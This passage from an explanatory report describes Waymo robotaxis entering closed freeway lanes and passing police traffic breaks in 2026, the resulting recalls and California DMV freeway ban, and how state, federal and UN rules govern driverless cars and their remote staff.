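The remedy did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. Officers may do this to clear debris or protect people at a crash. A car that gets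 past them could reach workers who expect no traffic.

The Waymo car briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers. A following-distance rule can't encode the purpose of a traffic break, so the car needs a separate rule never to pass emergency vehicles that are controlling traffic, and a reliable way to recognise them.

Waymo changed its operating limits the same day. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall notice as saying the change was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Limits like these work only if the company knows where they apply. Waymo could keep cars away from closures it had been told about, but a crew can close a lane at short notice, and the cars still had to recognise the cones.

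Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November. These trips would lower the company's average crash rate.

The entries also cluster by date, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes, whereas one human driver may correctly read a line of cones that the previous driver misread. A company could therefore close the road to its whole fleet as soon as one car enters a closed lane, instead of waiting for a committee to meet the next day.

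The sources don't show that fewer requests to remote agents caused any of these incidents. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo decided to reduce confirmations at dark traffic signals, but it attributed the spring freeway incidents to poor recognition and wrong priorities. Showing that withdrawing approval caused them would require evidence that the cars had previously sent requests for help at closed lanes, that agents had answered correctly and that Waymo had then stopped the requests.

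### Putting a person back behind the wheel

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It described the company's driverless freeway operations as "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the May incidents.

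MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the DMV had placed the freeway restriction on Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Waymo may still carry passengers on city streets. California has a third permit for testing with a safety driver, which leaves the company a way to collect evidence.

Waymo told the Associated Press that it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* said the company might run these tests outside California. Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its markets outside California, where the state's DMV has no authority.

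California used the same approach with Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left in place its permit to test with safety drivers. The suspension covered all roads in the state. The restriction on Waymo is narrower, which protects road workers without ending a service that has a different record in city driving.

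A specialist at the wheel can brake before the car enters a closed lane, whereas approving each action with a click would take too long at freeway speed. But the specialist has to notice the mistake without a prompt, which people do badly when mistakes are rare. Before relying on specialists as the main protection, Waymo should therefore measure how quickly they react to staged lane closures on a test track and monitor whether they are watching the road.

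After each takeover near a closed lane, engineers can use the simulated replays described earlier to estimate whether the car would have entered the lane. If Waymo counts only takeovers, its result will depend on how cautious each specialist is.

The DMV will review whether driverless freeway trips can resume once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to CBS News. The DMV's announced condition has no numerical limit. If it required cars to enter fewer than 1 in every 1,000 closed lanes they encountered, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closed lanes, and no entries, to show with 95% confidence that its cars met the limit.

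The company might reach 3,000 encounters faster by staging closures on a test track or simulating them. The tests would have to include cones that traffic has knocked over, missing signs, police vehicles without cones and closures that appeared after the last map update. Waymo would also need to report how often the new software brakes or changes lanes for cones that don't close the lane.

Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy for closed lanes by 30 November, according to Rivers. As an interim remedy, it had barred all 4,488 cars from freeways by 11 November. It had already completed the remedy for hidden traffic officers, the subject of a second recall filed the same day. Because the two faults affect different roads and actions, the company can restore one permission without waiting for the other.

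### Permits and rules for remote staff

California has no general rule requiring a remote agent to approve each manoeuvre of a driverless car. To get a driverless permit from the DMV, a company has to show that the car can drive without a person in it and can reach a safe condition if something fails. The company must also train remote staff and maintain a communication link that lets them monitor the car's status and talk to passengers. The rules leave the company to decide when the car has to wait for an answer from those staff.

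A company that charges passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Less than three months later, the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's driverless permission. Approval for a larger service area therefore doesn't guarantee access to every kind of road inside it.

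California's AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also requires an emergency telephone line for first responders and a way for them to talk to someone through the car. Emergency officials can order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. In an emergency, this deadline may protect people more than answering each car's separate request faster would.

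Texas has regulated driverless vehicles more lightly since it allowed them in 2017. Its new rules require companies to register with the state, prepare emergency plans with local police and take part in a public engagement portal, according to Texas Public Radio. Neither state specifies how many unsafe actions a remote agent or an automated screen must catch.

The US federal government doesn't approve a driverless system before a company puts it on the road. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes. The closed-lane entries became public in recall documents, but a company may have no duty to publish a near miss that it doesn't attribute to a defect.

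Under several federal proposals, companies would provide more evidence in advance. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require a safety case for automated vehicles. It would also raise the number of vehicles a manufacturer can sell each year under an exemption from existing standards, from 2,500 to 90,000. If the safety case is weak, its mistakes would affect many more cars under the higher limit. The proposed federal standards on blocking first responders, mentioned earlier, would address one consequence of a stopped car.

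The new UN rules go further by requiring a safety case, an audited safety management system and continued reporting once the vehicles are in use. The reporting matters most for faults like Waymo's, which appeared only after thousands of cars had been on the road. The rules don't automatically bind the United States, which never joined the 1958 UN agreement that many countries use to approve vehicles. It would have to adopt the parallel global rules through its own procedures.

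An older UN regulation already limits how long a car may depend on a person who doesn't answer. Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but can prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally after at least ten seconds' warning, during which it must keep driving safely. The time limit suggested earlier for a driverless taxi waiting for a remote agent would work similarly, but the right number of seconds depends on whether the taxi is at a quiet kerb or in a freeway lane.
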